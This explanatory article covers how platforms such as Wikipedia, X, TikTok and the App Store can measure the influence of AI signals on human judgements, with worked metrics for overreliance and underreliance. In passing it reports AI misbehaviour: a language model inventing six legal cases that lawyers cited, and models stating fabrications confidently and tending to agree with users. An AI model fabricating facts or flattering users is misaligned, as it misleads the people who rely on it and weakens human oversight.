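# How digital platforms can measure the influence of AI on human judgement

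## How platforms combine human and AI judgement, and what AI influence is

Social networks, app stores and online encyclopedias publish many judgements, such as that a post is misleading, an edit is vandalism, a video breaks the rules or most users like an app. Traditionally, volunteers, customers and paid moderators made these judgements. Many platforms now also use AI in the process and publish a *hybrid verdict*, a result that combines human and AI input. An operator can find out fairly easily how often its AI is right, but it is harder to find out how the AI affects the judgement of the people who work alongside it.

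An *AI signal* is any AI output that reaches a person making a judgement, such as a rating, verdict, draft or summary. The *initial judgement* is what that person decides before seeing the AI signal, and the *final judgement* is what they submit after seeing it. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, established independently of both the AI and the people being measured. A panel of experts does not supply ground truth if they read the AI's verdict before voting, because the AI may have swayed them too.

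### Four places where AI enters

On Wikipedia, the AI signal can come before any human judgement. Editors watch a running list of recent changes and undo the bad ones. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence aims to make Wikipedia friendlier and better* (2015) described ORES, a system that scores the quality of a new edit and estimates whether its author acted in good faith. Aaron Halfaker of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, built it because one-click tools for undoing edits had made it easy to treat newcomers' honest mistakes harshly. ORES was meant to influence editors, and influence is not a fault in itself. A later plan on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker, was to switch the predictions on by default for edit review on the wikis that had ORES. The filter that uses these predictions was still in use in February 2026, when a bug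 report on the tracker recorded that it had stopped working. An editor who uses the filter sees the score first, so there is no initial judgement to record. The score can also affect which edits get judged, because an editor who opens only those marked as probably damaging never judges the others.

Elsewhere, AI writes the content and people rate it. In Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X, volunteers write short corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes too, with humans still doing all the rating. X began allowing AI writers late that year, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Raters can reject an AI-written note but don't choose which facts go into it.

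In a third arrangement, the AI decides and people can appeal. According to company figures reported in IT-Online, TikTok removed 184.0 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. Automated systems detected and removed 178.0 million of them, about 97%, and TikTok reinstated 8.8 million videos after further review. A moderator who handles an appeal against an automated removal is reviewing a video the AI has already taken down, so the removal is itself an AI signal.

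Reversal rates are a poor measure of how often moderation gets decisions wrong. TikTok (2026) cites the reversal of "fewer than 5%" of its video removals between October and December 2025 as data about the accuracy of its moderation. This matches IT-Online's counts for the same quarter, in which TikTok reinstated 8.4 million of 175.3 million removed videos, or 4.8%. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a much higher rate: platforms in the EU reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them. The two figures are compatible because TikTok's is a share of all its removals, while the Commission's is a share of appealed decisions only, and covers many platforms and both human and automated moderation. Neither figure counts as errors the wrongful removals that nobody challenged or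 the rule-breaking videos that a system let through. A platform could also lower its reinstatement rate by making appeals tedious.

Apple's App Store uses AI to summarise judgements that people have already made. Since iOS 18.4, it has shown a short summary of an app's user reviews. According to Apple, a filter first removes spam, profanity and fraud. One language model then breaks each review into statements on a single topic, and another names the topics. The system selects topics, mainly by popularity, and picks statements that are consistent with the app's overall rating. A third model turns these into a paragraph of 100 to 300 characters. Some of these choices are editorial. For example, the system gives low priority to experiences outside the app, such as the quality of the food in reviews of a delivery service, though some customers might give them higher priority.

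During development, human raters checked thousands of sample summaries. They had to agree unanimously that a summary was safe, while a majority decided whether it was faithful to the reviews, correct in grammar and style, and useful to someone deciding whether to download an app. These are sensible tests of the text, but they don't show how the summaries affect people's decisions, because Apple reports no comparison between the downloads of people who saw a summary and those of people who did not. The summary is an AI signal to the next customer, even though humans wrote all the reviews it is based on.

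### A comparison with a judgement nobody made

*AI influence* is the difference between the judgement a person makes with an AI signal and the one the same person would have made without it. Suppose a Wikipedia editor sees that an AI score marks an edit as probably damaging, and she reverts it. She might have reverted it anyway because it was obvious vandalism, or she might have let it stand if she hadn't seen the score. The log would contain the same score and revert in both cases, so it can't show whether the score changed her decision.

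A platform could ask people whether an AI score influenced their verdict, but people are unreliable judges of how AI affects their own work. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they had AI tools, but believed they had been 20% faster. The study ​measured speed, and only with the tools of 2025. But if people can be wrong about something as tangible as whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, their own reports are weak evidence of whether a score influenced their verdict.

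Recording an initial judgement before the AI signal appears comes closer, but it is not quite the same thing. People sometimes change their minds on a second look without AI, and sometimes stick to their first judgement because they have already committed to it.

To estimate AI influence, an operator needs a comparison group. The operator randomly chooses which users or items get the AI signal, and those without it form the *holdout group*. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the signal, apart from random variation that shrinks as the groups grow. The difference between their judgements therefore estimates the average AI influence. If editors instead choose whether to switch on a filter, those who do may be keener or more experienced than those who don't, and comparing the two groups would mix the filter's effect with differences between the people. Comparing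 the month before a launch with the month after has a similar flaw, since the posts and the news have changed as well.

Even a good experiment measures only average effects. If an AI score raises half the raters' ratings and lowers the other half's by the same amount, the mean stays the same even though the AI has changed every rating. Experimenters can look for this by comparing the spread of the ratings, or by splitting the items according to what the AI recommended, but they cannot measure the AI's influence on a particular editor on a particular occasion.

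### Changing decisions, improving them, and saying whose they are

Three questions are easily confused: whether the AI changes people's decisions, whether it improves them, and whether users know whose judgement they are reading. The answers can differ. An AI signal that corrects as many verdicts as it makes wrong may change many of them without improving accuracy overall. AI may also improve a platform's verdicts while users still believe that volunteers reached them unaided.

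A holdout group is enough to show that AI changed people's judgements. Showing that it improved them also requires ground truth for both groups, to establish which of the differing judgements were correct. Users' beliefs about a verdict's origin are separate from both, and the operator must learn about them from users. For example, X labels AI-written notes, which shows that the platform disclosed their origin, but not that readers noticed the label or understood that humans had rated the notes.

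Operators can more easily obtain two other numbers, but neither measures influence. The first is the AI's own accuracy, which is measured without people and so can't show how the AI affects their judgement. A very accurate AI has no influence if raters ignore it, and it improves nothing if it is right only on items they already got right. It can even do net harm if raters reject its good advice but follow it on the few items where it is wrong and they would have been right. Experts seem vulnerable to bad advice too. Researchers writing in AI Frontiers report that bad AI predictions tend to make experts in several disciplines perform worse.

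The *agreement rate* is the share of people's final judgements that match the AI signal. People may match the AI because they followed it or because they recognised the same spam independently, as two volunteers who have never met often would. A high agreement rate is therefore compatible with no AI influence, and also with raters who approve whatever they see. The rate doesn't distinguish agreement on correct answers from agreement on mistakes. It also doesn't measure what readers of a published verdict think, because it doesn't count their judgements.

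### Errors that pass for human findings, and good advice that people discard

The main worry about hybrid verdicts is that people will approve an AI's mistake and the platform will publish it with their authority, making it look like a human finding. An *undetected error* is an AI error that no user, rater or reviewer has reported or corrected. Human approval may make such errors last longer, because readers have less reason to check something that people appear to have checked already. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, a review of about 60 papers, notes that calls for human oversight make users the last line of defence against AI failures. That defence fails if users accept incorrect output.

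Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe a well-known example from outside digital platforms. In 2023, lawyers submitted a court brief as their own work, unaware that a language model had made up six cases cited in it. The opposing side in court has a strong incentive to check a brief's citations, but nobody has that role for a summary of app reviews.

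Ibrahim's group uses *overreliance* broadly, to cover both accepting wrong outputs and delegating decisions that one should have kept. For a platform, the workable definition is the narrower one of following the AI where it is wrong. This is a behaviour, and a survey of how much raters trust the AI does not measure it, because people also follow advice to save time or avoid a risk.

The opposite failure is *underreliance*, rejecting the AI when it is right. As Ibrahim and colleagues recount, research on automation has treated the two as a pair since the 1990s, and later work used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. Overconfidence in one's own ability has a similar effect. Underreliance gets less attention, perhaps because it is even harder to detect. When a rater overrules a correct AI, the result looks like the mistakes raters made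 before the platform used AI.

An operator who tracks only overreliance or only underreliance on AI can make the other worse. A warning that the AI is often wrong will reduce overreliance, but it would eliminate it entirely if it persuaded everyone to ignore the AI even when it was right. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) conclude from earlier research that measures against overreliance can backfire, and they advise product teams to test each one on users before depending on it.

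### The case for routine measurement

Laboratory researchers have studied overreliance for decades. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring it must also become a central part of how companies deploy language models. One reason is that models state fabricated claims as fluently and confidently as true ones. Models also tend to agree with users, which discourages them from checking the answers. And people use the same model for programming, medical questions and personal advice, so its competence in one field can lead them to assume competence it lacks in another.

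Ibrahim and colleagues offer only limited evidence of how common overreliance is. They took 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and had three language models label each for overreliance. All three models flagged 147 reports, or 11%. One of the researchers then labelled a sample of 100 by hand without seeing the models' votes and agreed with them on 78, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance. They report that the sample contained 50 incidents the models had flagged, but their published rates imply 37. They claim only to describe rough trends. A larger limitation is that the database contains only reported incidents, so it misses AI errors that nobody noticed. The 11% share is therefore weak evidence of how often people overrely on AI in ordinary use.

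They anticipate the objection that overreliance is rare, or at least hasn't been shown to be common. They reply that the evidence is missing partly because valid measures are missing, and that slow harms such as the loss of skills will be well advanced before they show up. This is a good reason to measure overreliance, but it doesn't show that the problem is large, and a platform that measures it might find that it is small.

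Ibrahim and colleagues think better models are more likely to worsen the problem than remove it, because a capable system's remaining errors are more convincing and harder to catch, while law and society will still demand human oversight. A better model could make fewer errors overall while people notice a smaller share of them. Which effect is larger on a given platform is an empirical question, and last year's measurement may not hold for this year's model.

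They argue against leaving the problem to regulation and education, because a regulator cannot enforce a limit on something nobody can measure, and teaching users to be cautious achieves less when the product's design encourages them to rely on it.

The older measures came from settings in which a system recommended one option and a person accepted or rejected it. A long chat with a language model may not include such a choice. The model can produce arguments for both options, or a user can accept its argument and still decide the other way, which makes it unclear whether that user relied on it. Platforms partly avoid this problem because they record discrete decisions, such as whether an editor reverts an edit, a rater marks a note helpful, or a moderator restores a video. Reliance on drafts and summaries is harder to judge, since a rater can accept a note's conclusion but doubt one of its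 claims.

For the harder cases, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording how much of an AI's text people adopt, whether they click on its sources, and how confident they are in their final answers. When no answer is plainly correct, they would also judge reliance by outcomes. Under this proposal, a person overrelies if they rely on the model and don't get the desired outcome, and underrelies if they fail without the model when only relying on it would have brought success. Only the second definition considers what would have happened otherwise, so someone who followed the AI and failed counts as overreliant even if they would also have failed alone.

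## Measures of AI influence on a single judgement

Most measures of AI influence start from three records: the initial judgement, the AI signal and the final judgement. Researchers first used this sequence, which they call the judge-advisor system, to study how people take advice from each other. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a typical version with AI as the advisor. Participants read a profile of a stranger, made a yes/no prediction about that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show that they had read it. Finally, they made the prediction and rated their confidence again.

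The difference between a person's predictions before and after seeing the AI's output approximates the AI's influence, although the person might have changed their prediction without it. Researchers have derived more than a dozen measures from such pairs of predictions, and which one to use depends first on whether people give a number or a yes/no answer.

### Ratings on a scale

For numerical ratings, the usual measure is the *weight of advice*. It is the distance a person moves towards the AI's rating, as a share of the distance between that rating and their own:

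weight of advice = (final − initial) / (AI − initial)

Suppose a volunteer rates a note's helpfulness as 2 out of 10, sees that the AI gave it 6, and submits a 3. Her weight of advice is (3 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 0.25. A rater who ignores the AI scores 0, one who adopts its rating scores 1, one who moves past its rating scores above 1, and one who moves away from it scores below 0. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) prints the formula with absolute values, which is a mistake for this purpose because a volunteer who reacted to the AI's 6 by lowering her 2 to a 1 would score 0.25 instead of −0.25, as if she had moved towards it.

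When the AI's rating and the initial rating are the same, the denominator is zero and the weight of advice is undefined. An analyst has to leave these cases out, although the AI may have affected them by making a doubtful rater more confident or discouraging a second look. Leaving them out also complicates comparisons between AI models, because a model that usually gives the same rating as the raters leaves fewer and probably more contentious items in the average. Small gaps between the two ratings can also distort the average. If the initial rating is 5, the AI gives 5.1 and the rater ends on 6, the weight of advice is 10. An operator can report the median instead, or exclude cases where the gap is below a minimum fixed in advance.

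A mean weight of advice of 0.5 may come from raters who all moved halfway towards the AI's rating, or from a group in which half copied the AI and half ignored it. The mean also depends on how far the AI's ratings are from people's own. According to earlier research cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice that is far from their initial judgement, though clinicians have moved towards algorithmic estimates even when they strongly disagreed at first. A platform that replaces its model might therefore see the weight of advice fall only because the new ratings are further from raters' own.

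The weight of advice is calculated without the correct rating, so it is easy to use but can't show whether raters improved. To measure improvement, an operator must compare how far the initial and final ratings are from the correct one. The weight of advice is nearly useless for yes/no judgements, because it is 1 if the person switches to the AI's answer, 0 if they don't, and undefined if they already agreed with the AI.

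### The eight patterns of a yes/no judgement

A yes/no judgement can be right or wrong before a person sees the AI signal, and right or wrong afterwards. The signal can also be right or wrong, so there are eight possible patterns. Suppose volunteers judge whether each of 1,000 posts is misleading, with one volunteer per post. Unaided, they are right about 70% of the posts, and the AI is right about 80%. Their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the volunteer is right. Both are therefore right about 560 posts and both are wrong about 60. Only the AI is right about 240, and only the volunteer is right about 140. The volunteers then see the AI's answers and decide again.

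| Initial judgement | AI signal | Final judgement | Posts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 560 | The AI confirmed a right answer |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | The volunteer abandoned a right answer that the AI shared |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 70 | The volunteer resisted bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 70 | Bad advice misled the volunteer |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 144 | Good advice corrected the volunteer |
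| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 96 | The volunteer rejected good advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | The volunteer found the right answer although the AI shared the error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 60 | The AI confirmed an error |

The two zeros are an assumption: nobody abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) summarises the patterns in two shares. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong initial judgements that people correct when the AI is right, here 144 / (144 + 96), or 0.6. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of right initial judgements that people keep when the AI is wrong, here 70 / (70 + 70), or 0.5. Both shares leave out the four patterns in which the AI agreed with the initial judgement. If the person keeps their answer in these cases, there is no objective way to tell whether they relied on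 the AI or on themselves. If they then give a different answer, Schemmer and colleagues doubt that "reliance" is the right word.

Final accuracy in the example is (560 + 70 + 144) / 1,000, or 77.4%, up from 70%. The final judgement matches the AI signal on 834 posts, an agreement rate of 83.4%. Volunteers had already agreed with the AI on 620 of those posts before seeing its answer, so they changed only 214 judgements. An operator who used the agreement rate to measure influence would overstate influence almost fourfold.

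The average gain also conceals a large loss. Of the 200 posts that the AI got wrong, the volunteers judged 140 (70%) correctly before seeing its signal and 70 (35%) afterwards. Their accuracy halved on the posts where the platform most needs people to disagree with the AI. The platform now publishes 130 of the AI's 200 errors with a volunteer's approval, though the volunteers would have made 60 of those errors unaided. Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical difference between those 60 errors and the other 70, since leading a competent person away from the right answer is worse than failing to help someone who didn't know it.

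How much each share matters depends on how often each kind of disagreement arises. In the example:

final accuracy = 0.56 + 0.24 × relative AI reliance + 0.14 × relative self-reliance

With relative self-reliance at 0.5, AI advice makes volunteers more accurate than they are unaided once relative AI reliance exceeds 0.29. Matching the AI's own accuracy of 80% is harder, because volunteers who correct 60% of their errors would also have to keep 69% of their right answers when the AI's advice is wrong. Currently, the platform would publish more accurate verdicts without the volunteers.

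Assuming independent errors simplifies the arithmetic, but errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, because a post that fools an AI may fool people for the same reasons. Suppose the volunteers are still right about 70% of all posts, but about only half of the 200 that the AI gets wrong. With the same two shares, final accuracy is almost unchanged at 77.0%, but the agreement rate rises to 87.0%, and the volunteers' final accuracy on the posts the AI gets wrong is 25%.

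Both shares become unreliable when the relevant disagreements are rare. If the AI were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, 1,000 posts would include about seven on which only the volunteer was right, and relative self-reliance would be calculated from those seven alone. The shares also describe individuals, but a platform that publishes a majority verdict needs to know whether a correct majority stays correct after bad advice and whether good advice corrects a wrong majority.

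### What researchers measure in practice

*A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) called research on reliance on AI "rather chaotic and unstructured", with varied definitions and measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, still found little consensus on which measures to use. They reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Final accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of them. Thirteen measured overreliance, eight underreliance, ten relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance.

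The studies differ in which cases they count. Ten compared only the AI signal with the final judgement, so in the example they would count as overreliance all 130 posts on which volunteers ended up sharing the AI's error. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, who would count only the 70 posts on which volunteers had been right at first. The remaining two kept all eight patterns, but they use confusing names, such as "beneficial over-reliance" for when a person drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one.

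The *switch fraction*, which eight studies reported, measures how often people change their answer after seeing the AI's. Researchers divide the number of changes either by all judgements, which gives 21% in the example, or by only the judgements where the person and the AI initially disagreed, which gives 56%. Neither version separates changes for the better from changes for the worse.

Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so their review can't show how common the weaker measures are across the field. Its 22 studies also differ from work on a platform, because 20 mainly used laypeople or crowd workers (people paid per task online) and seven simulated the AI.

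Eight studies reported the agreement rate. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) explain how this rate relates to final accuracy, which is the share of cases in which people follow the AI when it is right plus the share in which they reject its answer when it is wrong. In the example, volunteers reject the AI's answer on 166 posts, so the agreement rate is 83.4%. Final accuracy would be 96.6% if all 166 answers were wrong and 63.4% if all were right. Schoeffer and colleagues also warn against judging a design by accuracy alone, because a new interface may raise accuracy just by getting people to follow a good AI more often, without making them any better at spotting its errors.

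### Influence metrics in four medical studies

Campagner and colleagues also find agreement an unsatisfactory measure, and propose a set of measures based on the eight patterns. They applied them to four experiments in which clinicians assessed medical images or heart traces, first alone and then with AI advice. They report a total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, though the participants they list for each study add up to 314. Of these, 274 took part in the endoscopy study, so that study dominates any pooled result.

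Their *influence index* is the change in chance-corrected agreement with the AI between the initial and the final judgement. Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when two parties agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree. In the 1,000-post example, if yes and no are equally common answers, chance-corrected agreement rises from 0.24 to 0.67, so the influence index is 0.43. The index is computed without ground truth, so it measures how persuasive the AI was, not whether the AI helped.

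*AI decision impact* measures the benefit of the AI as the odds of being right with it divided by the odds of being right without it. Values above 1 mean that people did better with the AI, and in the example it is 1.47. *Self-anchoring bias* compares the odds that people stick to a wrong answer despite good advice with the odds that they accept the advice. In the example it is 0.63, and values well above 1 indicate stubbornness.

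| Study | Agreement rate | Influence index | AI decision impact | Self-anchoring bias | Appropriate influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 0.13 | 1.21 | 1.90 | −0.05 |
| Spinal X-rays | 72% | 0.27 | 2.00 | 0.20 | −0.22 |
| Heart traces | 79% | 0.18 | 1.61 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 0.00 | 1.06 | 6.94 | −0.59 |

The X-ray and MRI studies show why the agreement rate is a poor measure of influence. Clinicians agreed with the AI about equally often in both, yet the X-ray group had the highest influence index of the four and the MRI group showed no influence. The 12 radiologists in the MRI study were already right 79% of the time, while the AI was right 80% of the time, and they seldom changed their minds. The X-ray figures come from only seven doctors and 12 images, or 84 judgements, so they are imprecise.

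*Appropriate influence* is harder to defend. It is the share of judgements in which people relied on the AI appropriately, corrected for chance. Where the AI agreed with the initial judgement, Campagner and colleagues count a right answer as appropriate reliance only if the person became more confident, and a wrong answer only if the person became less confident. A doctor who is right and fully confident both before and after seeing the AI's answer therefore counts against the AI. This may be why appropriate influence is negative in the X-ray study, even though the odds of a correct diagnosis doubled. In the 1,000-post example, the same verdicts could give an uncorrected share anywhere from 0.21 to 0.83, depending on how people's confidence changed.

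Another reason for caution is that published scores for the same experiment differ even under the same definition of appropriate reliance. For the heart traces, *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) reports 0.17, while Campagner and colleagues report 0.52. The gap may come from how *Calibrating Reliance* treats confidence. The paper also suggests corrective measures for scores below 0.2, so only the lower figure would trigger an intervention. An operator can avoid this problem by publishing the eight counts, so that anyone can compute the measure they prefer.

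Campagner and colleagues measure *automation bias* with an odds ratio that compares the right answers people gave up after bad advice with the right answers they kept despite it. They write that the ratio equals 1 when relative self-reliance is 0, but by their formula it equals 1 when people keep exactly half of the right answers that the advice contradicts, as the volunteers in the example do. They also argue that these ratios are statistically more precise than Schemmer's shares because they use every judgement in the denominator. That seems doubtful, since a thousand more posts on which everyone agreed would add almost no information about how people handle disagreement.

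### Following the AI too often, or on the wrong items

The volunteers in the example seem to have deferred to the AI both too much and too little. They lost half of their right answers when it contradicted them, but they would have scored higher by following it every time. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, trace this kind of contradiction to a definition of appropriate reliance that doesn't distinguish between two failures. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong items.

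To separate the two, Guo and colleagues define a person's *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which they end up with the AI's answer. The volunteers followed the AI in 214 of 380 disagreements, or 56%. Guo and colleagues then imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the item, the person's own answer and the AI's, knows how likely each is to be right given what the item looks like, and picks the better bet. The analysis compares four scores:

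- The *baseline* is the better of always trusting the person and always trusting the AI. In the example it is 80%.
- The *benchmark* is the score of the rational decision-maker. If the posts contained enough clues to settle every disagreement correctly, it would be 94%, because only the 60 posts that both got wrong would be lost.
- The *constrained benchmark* is the best score that the rational decision-maker could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the real people did. With 214 of the 380 disagreements going the AI's way, it is 91.4%.
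- The *actual score* is 77.4%.

The drop from the benchmark to the constrained benchmark is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The further drop to the actual score is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. Here the two losses are 2.6 and 14 percentage points. Guo and colleagues divide each by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is the most that combining person and AI could add, and get 0.19 and 1.0.

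By this measure, the volunteers followed the AI slightly too rarely, since the rational decision-maker would have followed it in 63% of disagreements. Their main problem was choosing when to follow it. Telling them to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would address at most the smaller loss, which came from how often they followed it.

The result depends on the 94% figure, which is an upper limit. If nothing in a post indicated whether the AI was right about it, the best policy would be to always follow the AI. The benchmark would then equal the baseline, and the two losses would be undefined because their denominator would be zero. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest two estimates. The upper estimate assumes that the correct answer to each observed item is knowable, which is too generous. The lower estimate comes from grouping similar items, learning whether the person or the AI does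 better on each group, and checking the result on held-out data. On a platform where almost every post is different, the two estimates may differ widely.

The volunteers had some ability to tell when the AI was right. They followed it in 60% of disagreements where it was right and in 50% where it was wrong. If they had followed it equally often but at random, final accuracy would have been 75.6%, so their discernment added about two percentage points.

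Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, Lai and Tan had asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with various kinds of AI help. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI outperforming the AI alone. Before asking volunteers to review an AI's work, an operator should check whether their opinions could add enough to improve on the AI's judgements.

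In another study, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a US law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers brought no measurable improvement, and the researchers suspected that the explanations had made people follow the AI too readily. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed it more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Participants would therefore need information about where the AI tends to fail, and general warnings about trusting it would do little good.

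Campagner and colleagues object that this approach ignores the rejection of bad advice. The reliance level alone does ignore it, but the framework as a whole accounts for it, because every piece of bad advice that people follow lowers the actual score.

The framework also lets an operator set the payoff for each outcome. Leaving up a video that incites violence may be worse than removing a harmless one, and the simpler shares don't account for that difference. The framework needs more data, though. Besides ground truth and the AI signal, it requires the answer each person gave before seeing that signal.

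### When the question changes the answer

Most of these measures need an initial judgement. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies collected one, partly because the review looked for measures that usually require it. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions involve no independent human judgement before the AI appears, as when a Wikipedia editor filters recent changes by AI score. They also object that people who have committed to an answer may anchor on it, so the experiment would understate how much the AI sways people who see it straight away.

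The bias could also run the other way. People who must form their own view first may examine the item more carefully and reject more bad advice. If so, asking for their view first improves the verdicts, and an operator who stops asking after measuring reliance this way will get worse results than it measured. Guo and colleagues count the extra thought as an advantage, because they find it hard to speak of reliance when someone has no view of their own to weigh against the AI's.

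The third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed is relevant to this objection. In it, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation along with the case, while others made a prediction before seeing the recommendation and could then revise it. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues think this conclusion should be re-examined, because the baselines and benchmarks differed between the conditions, and equal accuracy need not mean that both groups used the advice equally well. The experiment is some evidence that asking for an initial prediction doesn't greatly change the outcome, but it covers only one task, which is very different from content moderation.

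The alternative is to compare a group that judges with the AI signal to a holdout group that judges without it, so that nobody answers twice. In the 1,000-post example, the holdout group would correctly judge 70% of the posts the AI got right and 70% of those it got wrong. The group with the AI signal would correctly judge 88% and 35%, respectively. The operator can see both the help and the harm, provided the AI also scores the holdout group's posts and the platform hides those scores from the group.

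If nobody abandons an answer the AI confirms, the comparison also gives the two shares. On posts where the AI is right, the error rate falls from 30% to 12%, so people corrected 60% of their errors. On posts where it is wrong, the share of right answers falls from 70% to 35%, so people kept half of their right answers. If some people abandon answers the AI confirms because they distrust it, those changes offset changes towards the AI's answer, and the calculation understates the AI's influence. A comparison of groups also cannot identify which judgements changed.

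An experiment in which every group receives AI advice can compare ways of presenting the advice, but it can't show what people would have decided without it. For example, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) divided people assessing car listings into four groups, all of which received AI advice, in more or less detail and with or without explanations. It recorded how often people followed or rejected the advice when it was right and when it was wrong.

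A platform that wants to settle the matter for its own users can randomly assign them to four groups:

- people who judge once, without the AI signal
- people who judge once, with the AI signal
- people who judge, see the AI signal and judge again
- people who judge, look at the item again without the AI signal and judge again

Comparing the two groups that judge once measures the AI's influence in normal use. Comparing the final judgements of the two groups that see the signal measures the effect of asking for an initial judgement. The group that looks twice without the AI shows how often people change their judgement anyway, and the operator should subtract that rate before attributing changes to the AI. The extra groups need more users, but the operator can run them on a random sample and leave everyone else's workflow unchanged.

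### What people do, what they say and how much work they hand over

Surveys cost less than any of these measures, and the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review often asked about confidence, trust or mental effort as well, but the answers are a poor substitute for data on behaviour. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them. Attitudes can also change without any change in decisions. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label didn't affect their accuracy or their reliance on the advice. If a platform's moderators reacted the same way, a survey would detect an effect of the label that didn't appear in their verdicts.

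Behavioural measures have a gap of their own, because they treat reliance as accepting or rejecting an answer. A volunteer who writes a fact-check with an AI assistant may ask it for sources, discard two, rewrite its summary and keep its conclusion. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, try to measure how much of such work a person hands over. They split a recorded session into n steps and have a language model, GPT-5.2, replace each AI-assisted step with the steps an average person would have needed without AI. This gives an imagined session of m steps:

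offloading score = (m − n) / m

If someone completes a task in ten steps, two of them with AI, and those two would have taken eight steps by hand, then m is 16 and the score is 6/16, or 0.375.

In a test of the score, 40 freelance developers built small web applications with AI tools of their choice. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so a valid measure should give the one-hour group higher values. The average offloading score was 0.451 for the one-hour group and 0.308 for the four-hour group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.018). Ratings of mental workload were almost identical, at 3.63 and 3.56. The share of AI-written code in the final product was 15.2% for the one-hour group and 5.2% for the four-hour group, but it varied so much between people that the difference was not statistically significant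 (p = 0.072).

This is decent evidence that the score tracks something real, but weaker evidence that it works better than the alternatives. The share of AI-written code nearly tripled, and with 20 people in each group, the difference between p-values of 0.018 and 0.072 is weak evidence. The self-report in this comparison covered workload rather than reliance on the AI, and a hurried developer who delegates more may well feel just as busy.

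Padmakumar and colleagues also compared the score with how well participants understood their own code. The correlation was weak (−0.145), but it strengthened to −0.440 when they excluded a cluster of about 30% of participants who had relied heavily on AI and still understood the result. This cluster may be a genuine exception, since some of its members said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with the model. But removing people who don't fit a trend always strengthens it, so a threshold for overreliance derived from the remaining participants needs testing on new data.

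The score measures how much work the AI saved, not whether it changed the judgement, which is the larger limitation for a platform. A moderator could let an AI do all the reading and reach the verdict she would have reached anyway, or do nearly everything herself and be swayed by one misleading sentence. The counterfactual is also a language model's guess at what an average person would do, whereas a holdout group is real people working without the AI. Human judges did rate over 85% of a sample of the imagined steps as plausible. But the method requires recordings of keystrokes and screens, which paid staff might accept for a short study but volunteers probably wouldn't. For drafts, a saved version history is less intrusive and can at least show how much of the AI's text survived.

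### What a platform must log

Few of these measures are hard to calculate once the data exist, but a platform can't recover an initial judgement that its software has overwritten. The following fields are enough to calculate all of them except the offloading score, which also needs a recording of the work.

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The item, as the person saw it | Links judgements of the same item, and supplies the clues that the decision-theoretic benchmark uses |
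| A stable pseudonym for the person | One person's judgements resemble each other, so 100 from a single rater carry less information than one each from 100 raters |
| The randomly assigned group | Comparison with the holdout group, even for people who never opened the AI signal |
| Initial judgement, confidence and time | Weight of advice, the eight patterns, relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and the influence index |
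| The AI's output and model version, including output hidden from the holdout group | Every measure that compares people with the AI, or separates the items it got right from those it got wrong |
| What the person saw of the AI signal, and when | Confirms that the initial judgement came first, and that the signal reached the person at all |
| Final judgement, confidence and time, including items the person skipped | Every measure, and a check on whether the AI changes which items people judge |
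| Ground truth, its source and its date | Accuracy, the eight patterns, relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and the decision-theoretic losses |
| Successive versions of any draft | How much of the AI's text people kept, changed or deleted |

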